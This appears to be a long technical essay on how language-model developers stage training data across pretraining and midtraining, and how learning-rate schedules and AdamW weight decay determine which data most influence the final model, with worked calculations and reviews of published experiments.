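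K2's learning rate was still at its peak when pretraining ended after 15.1 trillion tokens. Most developers would have lowered it by then, because a high rate leaves noise in the parameters. The team instead averaged four checkpoints, saved 1,500 steps apart over the final 4,500 steps, and started midtraining from the average.

At the start of midtraining, the learning rate rose again, returning to the pretraining peak over 1,250 steps. It then fell linearly to a tenth of the peak over the rest of the first stage, so the reduction that the team had postponed during pretraining took place on more carefully selected data. The rate stayed at a tenth of the peak for the remaining three stages.

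The context length grew at the same time, from 8K to 32K, then 128K and finally 512K tokens. To keep distant positions distinguishable, the team also had to raise a constant in the model's position formula from 500,000 to 1 million and later to 10 million.

The K2 team added agent trajectories at the start of midtraining, when the context began to grow. A trajectory is a record of a model working through a task with tools, including each action and its result. Many developers reserve such data for post-training, but the K2 team mixed it with long documents during midtraining, partly in the chat format that the finished assistant would use. The team collected 106 million documents and trajectories, or 1.17 trillion tokens, for midtraining and post-training together.

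Much of this collection is unverified. Through midtraining and fine-tuning, the team only occasionally checked that the trajectories it trained on ended in the right answer, and it repeated the correct ones in the last phase of training. It calls this principle "behaviors before correctness", because it believes a failed attempt can still teach a model to explore a repository, plan, or recover from an error. The order concerns how the model approaches a task as much as what it knows. The team did not report a comparison with a model trained only on correct trajectories.

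Post-training then began with reinforcement learning in five separate domains, which produced five specialist models. The team merged them and fine-tuned the result on 330 billion tokens of demonstrations. That is slightly more than the last two midtraining stages combined, so midtraining and post-training differ little in token count in this recipe.

Four of the smaller K2-Horizon models were each pretrained on about 22 trillion tokens of a single mixture, then went through the same four midtraining stages. The 3.7-billion and 36-billion-parameter models saw identical batches at every step, and the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models saw the same corpus in a second order. When the team divided each model's loss by its final value, all four curves were nearly the same. This fits the finding that different shuffles of a mixture have similar effects, although the scaling would hide a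 constant gap between models, and loss measures only how well a model predicts text.

### How far a staged run is from a shuffle

A simple number can express how much a mixture changes. Let pᵢ be the share of source i in one stage and qᵢ its share in another. The distance between the mixtures is half the sum of the absolute differences:

d = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the stages have no source in common. It equals the smallest fraction of one stage's tokens that a developer would have to replace to get the other stage's mixture. The factor of one half is needed because each replacement lowers one source's share and raises another's, so the plain sum counts it twice.

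Nvidia gives the full shares for both phases of *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, so the calculation is easy to do:

| Source | Phase 1 (%) | Phase 2 (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality PDFs | 0 | 10.7 | +10.7 |
| Medium-quality PDFs | 0 | 2.5 | +2.5 |
| General instruction-style data | 1.6 | 4.0 | +2.4 |
| Legal data | 0 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Synthetic text from medium-quality web pages | 10.3 | 3.8 | −6.5 |
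| Unfiltered PDFs | 4.9 | 0 | −4.9 |
| Medium-quality web pages | 4.3 | 0 | −4.3 |
| Twelve other sources | 78.8 | 78.8 | 0 |

The absolute changes add up to 31.4 points, and the distance is half of that, 15.7%. Part of this distance comes from how the sources are labeled, because the selected PDFs in phase 2 belong to the same collection as the unfiltered PDFs in phase 1. If all PDFs count as one source, the distance falls to 10.8%.

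Nemotron's change between phases is nearly as large as the largest gap among the three candidates the K2 team considered for its pretraining mixture. That gap was 18.9%, between a mixture heavy in web text and one heavy in instruction-style data. However, the K2 team used broader categories, which tend to make distances smaller.

Chance can't explain a change this large. If each Nemotron phase had consisted of only a million independent draws from one mixture, random variation would have produced a distance of about 0.2%. The real phases contained far more draws, which would make the distance due to chance even smaller.

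A source that is missing from the first 75% of a run is even clearer evidence that the data were not fully shuffled. In a shuffle, each document has a one in four chance of landing in the last quarter, so the chance that n documents all land there is (¼)ⁿ, or about one in a million for ten documents. Nemotron's legal collection appears only in phase 2, where it fills roughly 5 billion tokens, and shuffling could not have put all of it there. The model had surely seen some legal text earlier, in the web pages of phase 1.

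Olmo 3's data changed much more sharply. From pretraining to midtraining, web pages fell from 76% to 27.5% of the mixture and PDFs from 13.6% to 5%, while synthetic mathematics, synthetic code, question-and-answer data, reasoning and instructions made up more than half of the midtraining data. The distance between the two mixtures is 61%, or 66% if a new crawl of scientific and educational sites counts as a separate source. But some of the new material restates the old, such as a mathematics set rewritten from web pages in a collection that was already used in pretraining.

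Distance takes no account of how long the stages are. If the two stages make up fractions w₁ and w₂ of the tokens, the share of all tokens that would have to change places to give both stages the same mixture is

2 w₁ w₂ d

For Nemotron this is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.157, or about 6% of the run (1.2 trillion tokens). For Olmo 3 7B it is only about 2%, or 120 billion tokens, because midtraining was so short. By this count Nemotron is further from a shuffled run, even though its mixture changed less abruptly. The count doesn't measure how much each of those tokens influenced the finished model, which depends heavily on the learning rate.

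Both measures also do not capture changes within a source. In its intensive stage, Solar Open 2 trained again on the best tenth of the data it had already seen. If selection were equally strict for every source, the shares would stay the same and the distance would be zero, even though the model would be training on better documents for the second time.

### Why developers stage their data

Good text is scarce relative to the number of tokens in a modern training run. One set of synthetic mathematics, with 10.7 billion tokens, made up 10.7% of Olmo 3's midtraining mixture but would have been only 0.18% of the 5.93 trillion tokens used in pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues considered a source for pretraining only if it could supply enough tokens to make a difference at that scale, and kept small but valuable sources for midtraining.

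*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean developer SK Telecom, describes a pool of 16.2 trillion tokens, about twice what the training budget covered. In the first stage, the company selected documents by educational value. From the second stage on, it also scored their difficulty and raised the thresholds in each subject. English web text fell from 3.68 trillion distinct tokens in the first stage to 0.22 trillion in the second.

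Training on longer sequences takes more compute per token because, in standard attention, the model compares each token with every earlier token in the sequence. A sequence of 512K tokens needs about 64 times as many comparisons per token as one of 8K. The K2 team used the longest sequences for only 2% of its run.

Training on long documents can also harm performance on short tasks. In a 10-billion-token trial, Ettinger and colleagues found that a mixture with 66% long-context data lowered scores on a set of ordinary tests by 2.5 points, while one with 34% lowered them by 0.8. They chose 34% and filled the rest with midtraining data, a form of replay. Solar Open 2's average score on more than 50 measures levelled off during general pretraining and rose again in the intensive stage, but it also slipped when Upstage extended the model's context. Upstage attributed the drop to the shift in the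 data, and merged four checkpoints into a model that scored higher than any of them.

A short final stage also makes it practical to test many datasets, because each test takes far less compute than repeating trillions of tokens of pretraining. To test a new dataset for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues typically mixed 5 billion tokens of it with 5 billion tokens of web text, then trained a partly finished model on the mixture while lowering the learning rate. They compared the result with a model that had trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. For mathematics, they tried 25 sources in 80 such runs.

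They also compared whole midtraining mixtures of 100 billion tokens. A model trained on a mixture heavy in mathematics, code and reasoning scored 60.8 on mathematics, against 27.5 for a model whose mixture left those out, but it did worse on general questions. The midtraining that produced this gap was less than 2% of the run. Because both mixtures came at the end, the comparison doesn't show whether the same data would have had as large an effect earlier.

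When a stage begins sometimes depends partly on events during the run. Nemotron 3 Ultra was still training on phase 1 data at about 16 trillion tokens when its loss began to climb. Nvidia never established the cause, but found that going back to the 15-trillion-token checkpoint and lowering the learning rate from there avoided the problem. It then cut the planned length of the run to 20 trillion tokens. The switch to higher-quality data also took place at the 15-trillion-token checkpoint, so the model trained on that data for the last quarter of the run.

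Upstage copied 5.69 billion of Solar Open 2's parameters, about 2.3%, from the previous model, Solar Open 1, and initialized the rest randomly. Shuffling Solar Open 2's data could not remove whatever effects of Solar Open 1's training remained in the copied parameters.

### Instruction-style and synthetic data before post-training

These models start learning to behave like assistants during pretraining, and much of their pretraining text is synthetic rather than written by people. Instruction-style data made up 14.7% of Nemotron's phase 1 and 17.1% of its phase 2, so the model saw it throughout pretraining. At least another 33% of phase 1 was synthetic text based on web pages. The ratio of synthetic to real text in Solar Open 2's general mixture was six to four, and the K2 team produced about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining.

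Some of this material is directly about conduct. Nvidia built a set of multiple-choice questions about moral situations from two existing collections of stories and social norms, and had another model write out reasoning for a subset of them. It presents this set, alongside others for factual recall and general questions, as a way to improve performance on moral scenarios. The data put worked examples of moral judgement into pretraining, well before any safety fine-tuning, though a model that reasons well about such questions may still act differently.

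Ettinger and colleagues kept questions, chats and other task-like data out of Olmo 3's pretraining, partly because there was too little of it and partly because its outsized effect on test scores would have made other datasets harder to compare. They added it in midtraining, where instruction data made up 6% of the mix and reasoning traces 8%. Before any post-training, a 100-billion-token trial with both kinds averaged 50.7 on their tests, compared with 48.8 for a trial without them.

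In a small trial late in training, Ettinger and colleagues marked the turns of conversations in this early instruction data with special chat tokens that had not appeared in pretraining. The model began to produce those tokens in its answers, and its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 49 to 0. The score fell mainly because the scoring program could no longer read the answers, and most of the model's knowledge of mathematics was probably intact. Using ordinary text instead of the special tokens caused no such collapse, and the team finally separated the turns with blank lines.

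## How the learning rate decides which data count

A batch moves the parameters much further when the learning rate is high than it would at the end of the run. Developers usually lower the rate at about the time they bring in their most carefully chosen data. These late batches therefore each have less effect, but little training follows to overwrite what the model learns from them.

### Two effects of a falling learning rate

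Take again a model with a single parameter θ, in which each step covers a fraction η of the distance to a target. Suppose that all the data now share one true target, but each batch gives only a noisy estimate of it, with standard deviation σ. At a constant learning rate θ never settles. It keeps wandering around the target with a variance of

ησ² / (2 − η)

The typical error is about 7% of σ with η = 0.01 and about 2% with η = 0.001, so lowering the learning rate tenfold cuts the error to about a third.

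It also cuts the effect of each new batch to a tenth. If the developer switches to data with a different target just as the rate falls, θ will cover only about 10% of the distance to the new target in 100 steps, compared with 63% at the old rate.

Developers lower the learning rate so that the noise in individual updates averages out. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between early training, which has to move the parameters away from their random starting values, and late training, which has to average over many updates to cancel the noise. The paper reports that lowering the rate linearly to zero usually beat the common practice of stopping at a tenth of the peak. A 610-million-parameter model trained on 80 tokens per parameter with decay to zero reached a lower loss than one trained on 200 tokens per parameter with decay to a tenth.

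The second effect does little harm if the data are shuffled, because the last batches contain the same kinds of data as earlier ones, but it can do a lot of harm when the last batches hold the best data.

### Cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules

Most schedules start with a warmup, in which the rate rises from near zero so that the large gradients of an untrained network don't destabilize the run. After that, two shapes are common. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes both and gives a formula for the cosine schedule, in which the rate falls along a smooth curve:

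η(s) = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min)(1 + cos πs)

Here s is the fraction of the post-warmup run completed, from 0 to 1. If the minimum rate is a tenth of the peak, the rate is 55% of the peak halfway through and 12% nine tenths of the way through.

In a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the learning rate stays at its peak for most of the run and falls only in a final stretch. One advantage is that the main run can continue indefinitely at a constant rate, and the developer can branch off a short decay whenever they need a finished model (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*). A cosine schedule depends on how long the run will be, so a developer who gets more data or computing time can't simply extend the run.

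Warmup-stable-decay and cosine schedules can produce equally good models. In a small-model comparison in *IMU-1* (2026), both reached a final training loss of 3.125 when the warmup-stable-decay schedule used the last 20% of the run for decay. Decaying over 10% of the run gave 3.234, and decaying over 30% gave 3.172. Wen and colleagues, however, found that the exact length of the decay made little difference as long as it was near 10%.

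*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) compares the loss curves, which look very different during training. Under the constant rate, the loss falls slowly, then drops sharply as soon as the rate starts to decay. Under cosine, progress slows towards the end.

### The river valley

Wen and colleagues explain the sharp drop with a picture of the loss as a landscape. A river runs along the bottom of a steep valley and descends gently. The simplest version has two parameters:

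L(x, y) = ½γy² − x

Here x is the distance downstream, y is the distance from the river, and γ, which is large, sets how steep the valley's sides are. The slope along the river is constant, so each step moves x by η, and total progress downstream equals the sum of the learning rates so far. Gradient noise moves y back and forth across the valley, which adds an amount to the loss proportional to the current learning rate.

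A high learning rate therefore carries the model downstream quickly but keeps it high on the hillsides, so the measured loss hides much of the progress. When the rate falls, the model sinks towards the river and the loss drops. Most of that drop reflects earlier learning. A developer who switches to better data at the same time may credit the new data with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

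To test this picture, Wen and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and saved it after 20 and 25 billion tokens. When they blended the two sets of parameters in varying proportions, the loss traced a valley between the two checkpoints, as expected if they lay on opposite hillsides. In a second run they lowered the rate between 20 and 25 billion tokens, and the loss fell smoothly from the first checkpoint to the second.

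Wen and colleagues also propose a reason for the shape. Some tokens are nearly certain given the text before them, such as the last word of a well-known fact, while others could be any of many words. They built a toy language in which the model predicts a resident's name from a city. In some cities almost everyone has the same name, and in others the names vary widely. The cities with varied names produced the steep directions. The stable phase taught the model the nearly certain names, and the decay phase improved its probabilities for the varied ones.

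If real text works the same way, a model learns facts mostly while the learning rate is high, and learns how to divide probability among several acceptable continuations as the rate decays. Whether a reply is frank or evasive depends partly on how the model divides that probability, so annealing could affect dispositions more than knowledge. Wen and colleagues did not test whether this holds for behavior, and a language of names and cities is very different from the text a chat assistant produces.

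*Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) discusses a competing explanation of the sharp drop alongside the river valley. Standard theory for convex losses, which have a single basin, gives an upper bound on the final loss, and this bound has the same shape as the observed curve. If this explanation is right, the drop need not depend on anything specific to language.

### The weight of each step under AdamW

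The one-parameter model gave later steps more weight because each step overwrote part of what came before. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, has a similar property for a simpler reason. At every step it shrinks all the parameters slightly, which developers call weight decay, and then adds an update:

θₜ = (1 − ηₜλ) θₜ₋₁ − ηₜuₜ

The number λ sets the strength of the weight decay. The update u is the smoothed gradient divided by its typical size, so updates stay about the same size throughout training.

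Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, pointed out that this is a moving average in disguise. If xₜ stands for −uₜ/λ, the same equation reads

θₜ = (1 − ηₜλ) θₜ₋₁ + ηₜλxₜ

Each new set of parameters is a weighted average of the old set and xₜ. Step i enters with a weight of ηᵢλ, and every later step j multiplies that weight by (1 − ηⱼλ). Its weight in the final model is therefore

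cᵢ = ηᵢλ ∏ (1 − ηⱼλ)

where the product runs over all steps j after i. These weights, plus the weight left on the starting parameters, add up to 1. A high learning rate at step i increases that step's weight, and high rates afterwards reduce it.

Suppose a run has 100,000 steps, a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, and ignore warmup. At a constant rate, ηλ is 0.00003 at every step, which adds up to 0.3 over a tenth of the run. The last tenth has a weight of

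1 − e^(−0.3) ≈ 0.26

and the first tenth, which 90,000 further steps have shrunk, has

e^(−2.7) − e^(−3) ≈ 0.017

With linear decay to zero, ηλ adds up to only 0.015 over the last tenth, whose weight falls to 1 − e^(−0.015), or about 1.5%. The first tenth keeps e^(−1.215) − e^(−1.5), or about 7.4%. The same calculation for other schedules gives the following weights:

| Schedule | First tenth | Tenth with most weight | Last tenth | Starting parameters |
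|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.7% | Tenth, 25.9% | 25.9% | 5.0% |
| Constant, then linear to zero over the last tenth | 2.0% | Ninth, 22.3% | 13.9% | 5.8% |
| Constant, then 1% of the peak after 70% of the run | 4.2% | Seventh, 25.7% | 0.3% | 12.1% |
| Cosine to a tenth of the peak | 6.7% | Fifth, 11.4% | 3.2% | 19.2% |
| Linear to zero | 7.4% | Fifth, 10.5% | 1.5% | 22.3% |

With a constant learning rate, the last tenth of training has about 15 times the weight of the first tenth, while with linear decay to zero it has about a fifth of the first tenth's weight. Under the warmup-stable-decay schedule in the second row, the last tenth has nine times as much weight as it does under linear decay, and the steps with the most weight are those just as the decay begins.

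The figures also depend on λ. With almost no weight decay, earlier updates barely shrink, and each step's weight is proportional to its learning rate. The last tenth of training would then have 10% of the weight at a constant rate and 1% with linear decay.

### Testing a finished model on its own training data

The weights describe how much of each update remains in the parameters, but the model may no longer benefit from an update that is still there. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured this more directly. They took a finished model, went back through its training batches in order, and computed its loss on each one:

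L_re(t) = L(Bₜ; θ_T)

Here Bₜ is the batch from step t and θ_T is the final parameters. The paper calls the result a training re-evaluation curve. The data were shuffled, so batches from different parts of the run were equally difficult on average. If the model had retained them all equally, the curve would be flat.

In a run whose learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, the curve was lowest just before the drop and rose afterwards. The ordinary training loss, which is measured on batches the model hasn't seen yet, fell steeply over the same period. The model was getting better at predicting text in general while retaining less of the text it was training on.

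This agrees with the third row of the table, but the weights don't predict what happens earlier in training. Bergsma and colleagues ran a schedule in which the learning rate repeatedly rose and fell. Late in the run, the curve dipped wherever the weights were high, but similar rises in the weights early on produced little or no dip.

Bergsma and colleagues propose that this happens because a gradient is accurate only at the parameter values where it was computed. Suppose that, as one parameter varies, the loss on some batch has two low points, at 2 and at 8. The parameter is at 3 when the model trains on the batch, so the update moves it down towards 2. Thousands of later batches then move it to 7. The early update is still part of the sum that makes up the parameter, but it now pulls the parameter away from the nearest low point, at 8. Bergsma and colleagues call this minimizer drift. The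 longer training continues after a batch, the further the nearest low point for that batch is likely to have moved.

Their formula for the shape of the curve combines the weights with a correction for drift:

predicted curve = 1 − c(t)^p · t^m

In this formula t is the fraction of the run completed, from 0 to 1, and c(t) is the AdamW weight, rescaled because the formula predicts only the shape. They fixed p at 0.5 and fitted m. A larger m means early updates lose more of their effect. With m = 3, the correction multiplies the weight term by 0.125 halfway through the run and by 0.73 nine tenths of the way through.

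The best value of m depends on the number of training tokens per parameter and on the AdamW timescale, 1/(ηλT), which is the fraction of the run over which the optimizer averages its updates. In the worked example, the timescale is a third of the run. Bergsma and colleagues fitted this relationship on models with 111 million parameters and used it to predict curves for models with up to 3.3 billion. The correlation between the predicted and actual curve shapes was about 98% for the larger models, so a developer can estimate the curve before training starts.

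A comparison of two runs with 3.9 billion parameters supports the drift explanation. Both runs used the same data, batch size, weight decay and learning rates, so they had the same weights c. One started from random parameters and the other from a model already trained on about 900 billion tokens. The pretrained model's parameters had less far to move, and its curve followed c closely, while the curve of the run from random parameters matched c only near the very end.

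### Where to put the best data

The final model retains data best where the curve is low, so Bergsma and colleagues expected scarce, valuable data to help most if placed there. They tested this on models with 610 million parameters, each trained on 50 billion tokens. Of these, 45 billion were general text with no GitHub code, and 5 billion came from a code-heavy blend that was 30% GitHub. They trained ten models per schedule, each with the code blend in a different tenth of the run, and then measured the loss on held-out text from the same blend.

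Under all three schedules tested, the best slot for the code was the tenth of the run where the curve was lowest. When the rate dropped to 1% after 70% of the run, that slot came before the drop. A developer who followed the usual practice of saving the code for the final low-rate stretch would have gained less from it.

Under linear decay to zero, the best slot was the last tenth, even though it has only about 5% of the total weight. With this test's settings, the weights peak about 70% of the way through. Those earlier updates have more weight, but drift has made them lose more of their usefulness. The 1.5% in the worked example therefore doesn't mean that data at the end of such a run have almost no influence. The curve did turn upwards in the very last steps, so a smaller batch of special data would probably do best a little before the end.

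Putting code at the lowest point raised the loss on general text the most, because it displaced general text from where the model would have retained it best. Every slot beat leaving the code blend out, but only the best slot beat shuffling it evenly through the whole run.

The larger test used the 3.9-billion-parameter model that had trained on 900 billion tokens with decay to zero. Bergsma and colleagues raised the learning rate, trained the model on another 18 billion tokens, and lowered the rate to zero again. They put 1.3 billion tokens of a mathematics-heavy blend either about 60% of the way through this extra training, where the curve was low, or at the end. The earlier position gave a lower loss on held-out mathematics at all three peak rates they tried. The differences were small, as the blend made up only 0.14% of all the training steps. At the highest rate, even the earlier position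 left the model worse on mathematics than before the extra training.

That highest rate produced the deepest valley in the curve but the worst result on held-out mathematics. The same problem appeared among the smaller models, where the last tenth of training under decay to a tenth of the peak rate beat many slots under decay to zero, even though its re-evaluation loss was higher. The curve ranks positions within one set of optimizer settings but is little help in choosing the settings. Bergsma and colleagues suspect that under some settings the model lowers its loss on a batch by memorizing it, and under others by learning patterns that carry over to new text.

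Frontier models have far more than 3.9 billion parameters, and the predictor is specific to AdamW, although other optimizers with weight decay have similar weights. All of these results concern loss on text. Putting examples of honest behaviour at the lowest point should help a model predict such examples, but no run tested whether it would make the model behave more honestly. Loss is also only one measure of memory. Bergsma and colleagues note that a 2023 study of Pythia found that the passages the models could recite word for word were spread roughly evenly through training, with little sign that order mattered.

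### Why annealing helped one Llama 3 model and not another

The curve may also explain a puzzling result from Meta. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes annealing its models on the training questions of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and then testing them on separate questions from the same benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, while the 405-billion-parameter model hardly improved. Meta concluded that the larger model already reasoned well enough to need no examples from the benchmarks.

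Bergsma and colleagues think the larger model had almost no chance to learn from the annealing data. Its learning rate had already fallen from a peak of 8 × 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁷ when annealing began, and then fell to zero over the last 40 million tokens, or about three steps at 16 million tokens per batch. If λ was 0.1, those steps together had about one ten-millionth of the weight in the final model.

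The arithmetic is sound, but it applies to the benchmark test only if that test used the same short schedule as the final release, and Meta doesn't give the test's length. The figure of 40 million tokens is also odd, because Meta averaged several checkpoints from the annealing phase, and three steps would leave very little to average. When Meta used annealing to judge new datasets on the 8-billion-parameter model, it trained on 40 billion tokens. If the 405-billion-parameter model had a similarly long phase, the explanation based on the weights would be much weaker. Annealing the large model on the same questions for thousands of steps at a higher learning rate would show which explanation is right.

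### Choosing the data and the learning rate together

If the learning rate determines how much late data can teach, changing only the rate should change the best order for the data. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports such a reversal, based on more than 250 runs. In the main experiment, a model with 630 million parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens, a fixed share of which was mathematics. The researchers could save all the mathematics for the end or start it earlier and mix it with web text.

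Introducing the mathematics data earlier gave a lower loss on held-out mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout the 21 billion tokens, but saving it all for the end was better when the rate stayed constant. The same reversal occurred with 10%, 25% and 48% mathematics, and in a second model with 3 billion parameters and a different architecture.

A simplified model in the same work explains why. How far the parameters move towards fitting the mathematics depends on the sum of the learning rates over all the steps that use it:

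R = Σ ηₜγₜ

where γₜ is the share of mathematics in the batch at step t. At a constant rate, R is the same wherever the mathematics goes. Timing then affects only the noise, and a final block of pure mathematics removes the most noise from the parameters that mathematics depends on. If the rate is falling, moving some mathematics earlier raises R, and this gain can outweigh the extra noise.

The best results came from changing both schedules. In all 19 sets of runs that varied the start of the decay, the lowest loss came from keeping the rate high when the mathematics was added and lowering it only over the last 10% to 40% of the period that contained mathematics. Nemotron 3 Ultra and Olmo 3 instead started lowering the rate as soon as the new data was added. These experiments scored only one subject, while the developers of those models cared about many, so the results don't show that their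 recipes were wrong.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar interaction in a 100-million-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. Under a warmup-stable-decay schedule, raising the share of curated data in the last tenth of the run gave the best score, 38.1. Under a cosine schedule, the same change made the model slightly worse. In the worked example, the last tenth has about four times as much weight under warmup-stable-decay as under cosine. Luo and colleagues found the same conflict when they sorted data by quality.

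The schedule also limits how often a developer can reuse good data. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), loss on held-out text began to rise after fewer repetitions when the decay started earlier, and after the most repetitions when the rate stayed constant. The suggested reason is that a model trained at a low rate fits repeated examples more closely and starts to memorize their details.

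Developers can avoid part of the conflict by reducing noise in another way, such as averaging checkpoints, as the K2 team did before midtraining. Larger batches also reduce noise, because their gradients average over more examples. *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes making batches smaller when the better data arrive, so that the model takes more steps on the same number of tokens, and enlarging them at the end to suppress the noise. A 15-billion-parameter model midtrained this way on 108 billion tokens had an average accuracy 1.7 points higher than with a warmup-stable-decay schedule and 3.0 points higher than with cosine.

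## Whether good data help more when they come late

When a developer switches to better data at the end of a run, the model's scores often jump. But the model is usually seeing data it would otherwise not have seen, seeing them late, and seeing them while the learning rate is falling. To find out whether lateness itself helps, a researcher has to train two models on the same data in different orders, and few experiments do this.

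### What the usual tests hold fixed

Most tests of late data vary the data but keep their position in training fixed. For example, Ettinger and colleagues used short annealing runs to compare candidate datasets for Olmo 3 with plain web text. If a candidate does better, it helped more than the web text it replaced in the last 10 billion tokens, but it might have helped just as much a trillion tokens earlier.

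Nvidia's ablations for its Nemotron 3 models have the same limit, because the comparison models never saw the added data. Adding fact-seeking data to the last 100 billion tokens raised the score on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 40.24 to 50.16. Adding legal data raised the score on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, from 64.6 to 74.7. These large gains show that the added data helped, but not that they helped more because they came late. To test that, Nvidia would have needed another model trained with the same data spread through the whole run.

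The learning rate can matter a great deal even when the data and their position are fixed. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* reports an extreme case, from models with 150 million parameters trained on 4 billion tokens. Kotha and Liang put a small set of mathematics, repeated 32 times, in the last 3% of the steps. They then compared a learning rate that fell throughout training with one that fell only over the last 10%. The model whose rate fell throughout would have needed about 28 times as much mathematics to do as well as the other. While it trained on the mathematics, its learning rate averaged less than 2% of the peak, compared with about 16% for the other model.

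The learning rate does not always have such an effect. When the Allen Institute for AI tried different peak learning rates for OLMo 2, the final scores were nearly equal, at 73.8 and 73.9. A higher peak leaves more noise for the final decay to remove, so how much the score rises during annealing is a poor measure of how good the annealing data are.

### Two experiments from 2024

Blakeney, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Does your data spark joy?*, helped popularise late upsampling, which means raising a source's share of the mixture late in training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, and for the last 20% of the run they replaced their largest and least filtered web data with more code and specialist sources. Compared with keeping the original mixture to the end, this raised MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) from 35.69 to 42.59, GSM8K from 14.71 to 22.97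 and HumanEval from 17.23 to 23.40.

The two runs saw different data in total. Based on the published shares, the upsampled run got about 127 billion tokens from specialist sources, and the other got 72 billion. Blakeney and colleagues argue that their late mixture isn't just a better mixture, because its benefits levelled off. They tried it for the last 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of training. GSM8K kept improving, but MMLU was highest at 10% and the average over their whole test suite was highest at 20%. As they say, this makes it unlikely that the late mixture would have been best for the entire run, but the experiment doesn't compare late specialist data with the same data shuffled in.

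The 5% version gives the strongest hint that position matters. It added only 14 billion tokens, or 19%, to the total from specialist sources, yet MMLU rose by 4.5 points. However, MMLU was an unstable measure for this model. Halfway through training the score was 24.70, about what guessing among four answers would give. When Blakeney and colleagues removed the mathematics from a 10% upsampling stage, MMLU fell to 29.71, well below the run with no upsampling, and reading comprehension fell from 43.35 to 26.48. It isn't obvious why reading comprehension should depend so heavily on mathematics data. Some of these swings may come from how well the model handles the test format.

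In *Maximize Your Data's Potential*, Feng, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) compared ordered and shuffled versions of the same data, using models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. One model was trained in two phases. The first 60% of its training was mostly web text, and the last 40% had more mathematics, only the best web pages, and a few examples of the kind used in fine-tuning. A second model got the same sources in the same total amounts, but in random order. A third got each source in proportion to its size.

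| Shares and order | MMLU | Reasoning | GSM8K | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares by size of source | 49.78 | 56.48 | 19.64 | 24.96 | 45.17 |
| Chosen shares, random order | 56.49 | 59.69 | 30.86 | 35.55 | 51.12 |
| Chosen shares, two phases | 56.28 | 60.34 | 40.33 | 38.33 | 52.86 |

Choosing a better data mix raised the average score by 5.95 points, and ordering the data raised it by another 1.74. Feng and colleagues report the second gain as 3.4%, relative to the score of 51.12 before ordering. Most of the gain from ordering came from GSM8K and code, and MMLU didn't improve.

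Feng and colleagues picked the two-phase run from ten combinations of mixtures, and then from several lengths of the second phase, using the same tests on which they compared the models. This gave it an advantage over the random-order model, which was a single run. But all ten combinations scored at least 36.62 on GSM8K, far above the 30.86 for random order, so selection can't explain the gain on that test.

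The amounts of mathematics strengthen the case for putting good data late. Mathematics made up 2.9% of the first phase and 24% of the second, or about 11% of the random-order model's training data. In a version that switched to the second phase's mix for only the last 10% of training, mathematics was about 5% of the total, and nearly half of it came in that last tenth. This version scored 33.13 on GSM8K, slightly higher than the random-order model, which was trained on over twice as much mathematics.

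The improvement in code needs a different explanation, because code made up 20% of both phases. The fine-tuning examples are a likelier cause, since they appeared only in the second phase. In another set of runs, training on these examples eight times instead of once raised the code score from 30.57 to 37.01, although they were about 1% of the second phase. Such examples show a model how to answer a question as well as what the answer is. If late examples mostly help a model learn how to answer, benchmark scores will overstate how much it has learned from them.

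A second phase of 40% had the best average, and 50% was slightly worse. The benefit of a second phase is less certain, because the paper gives two very different averages for a model that never switched, 48.40 and 37.68. Feng and colleagues also trained in two phases on 15 trillion tokens, but they compared this approach with random order only at one trillion. Nvidia still used this result in designing later models. *Nemotron-H* (2025) cites the 3.4% gain and describes a four-phase run that changed its data mixture at 60% and 80% of training and again for the last 380 billion tokens.

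High-quality data sometimes help most before the very end of training. Bergsma and colleagues found that when the learning rate dropped sharply after 70% of the run, such data helped most before the drop.

### Why cleaner data might work best at the end

There is a theoretical reason to expect late data to matter even at a constant learning rate. Zhu and colleagues analyse a simple regression model in which good and bad data have the same correct answers, but the bad data contain more random error. The expected error at the end of training, after a training time T, is roughly

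T^(−s) + η ∫ K(T − t) · σ²(t) / b(t) dt

The first term is what the model hasn't yet learned, and it shrinks faster if s is large, which means an easier problem. The second term adds up the noise from every moment t of training. Here σ² is the amount of noise in the data, b is the batch size, and K says how much of the noise from an earlier moment is left at the end:

K(u) = (u + 1)^(−(2 − 1/β))

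The constant β describes how quickly the features of the data become less important, from the largest to the smallest. If β is 2, noise from 99 units of time before the end has a thousandth of the effect of noise at the end, because later training corrects most of it. No training follows the last batches to correct their errors, so they should be the cleanest.

This advice depends on the batch size. Zhu and colleagues show that good data belong wherever the following quantity is largest:

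K(T − t) / b(t)²

The batch size counts twice because a large batch uses up more of the scarce good data and has already averaged away much of the noise. At a constant batch size, the quantity is largest at the end. If the batch size grows in proportion to the square root of K, the quantity stays the same throughout, so it makes no difference where the good data go. This schedule is best when noise is the main obstacle. When learning is the main obstacle, the best plan is to keep batches small for most of the run and put the good data last.

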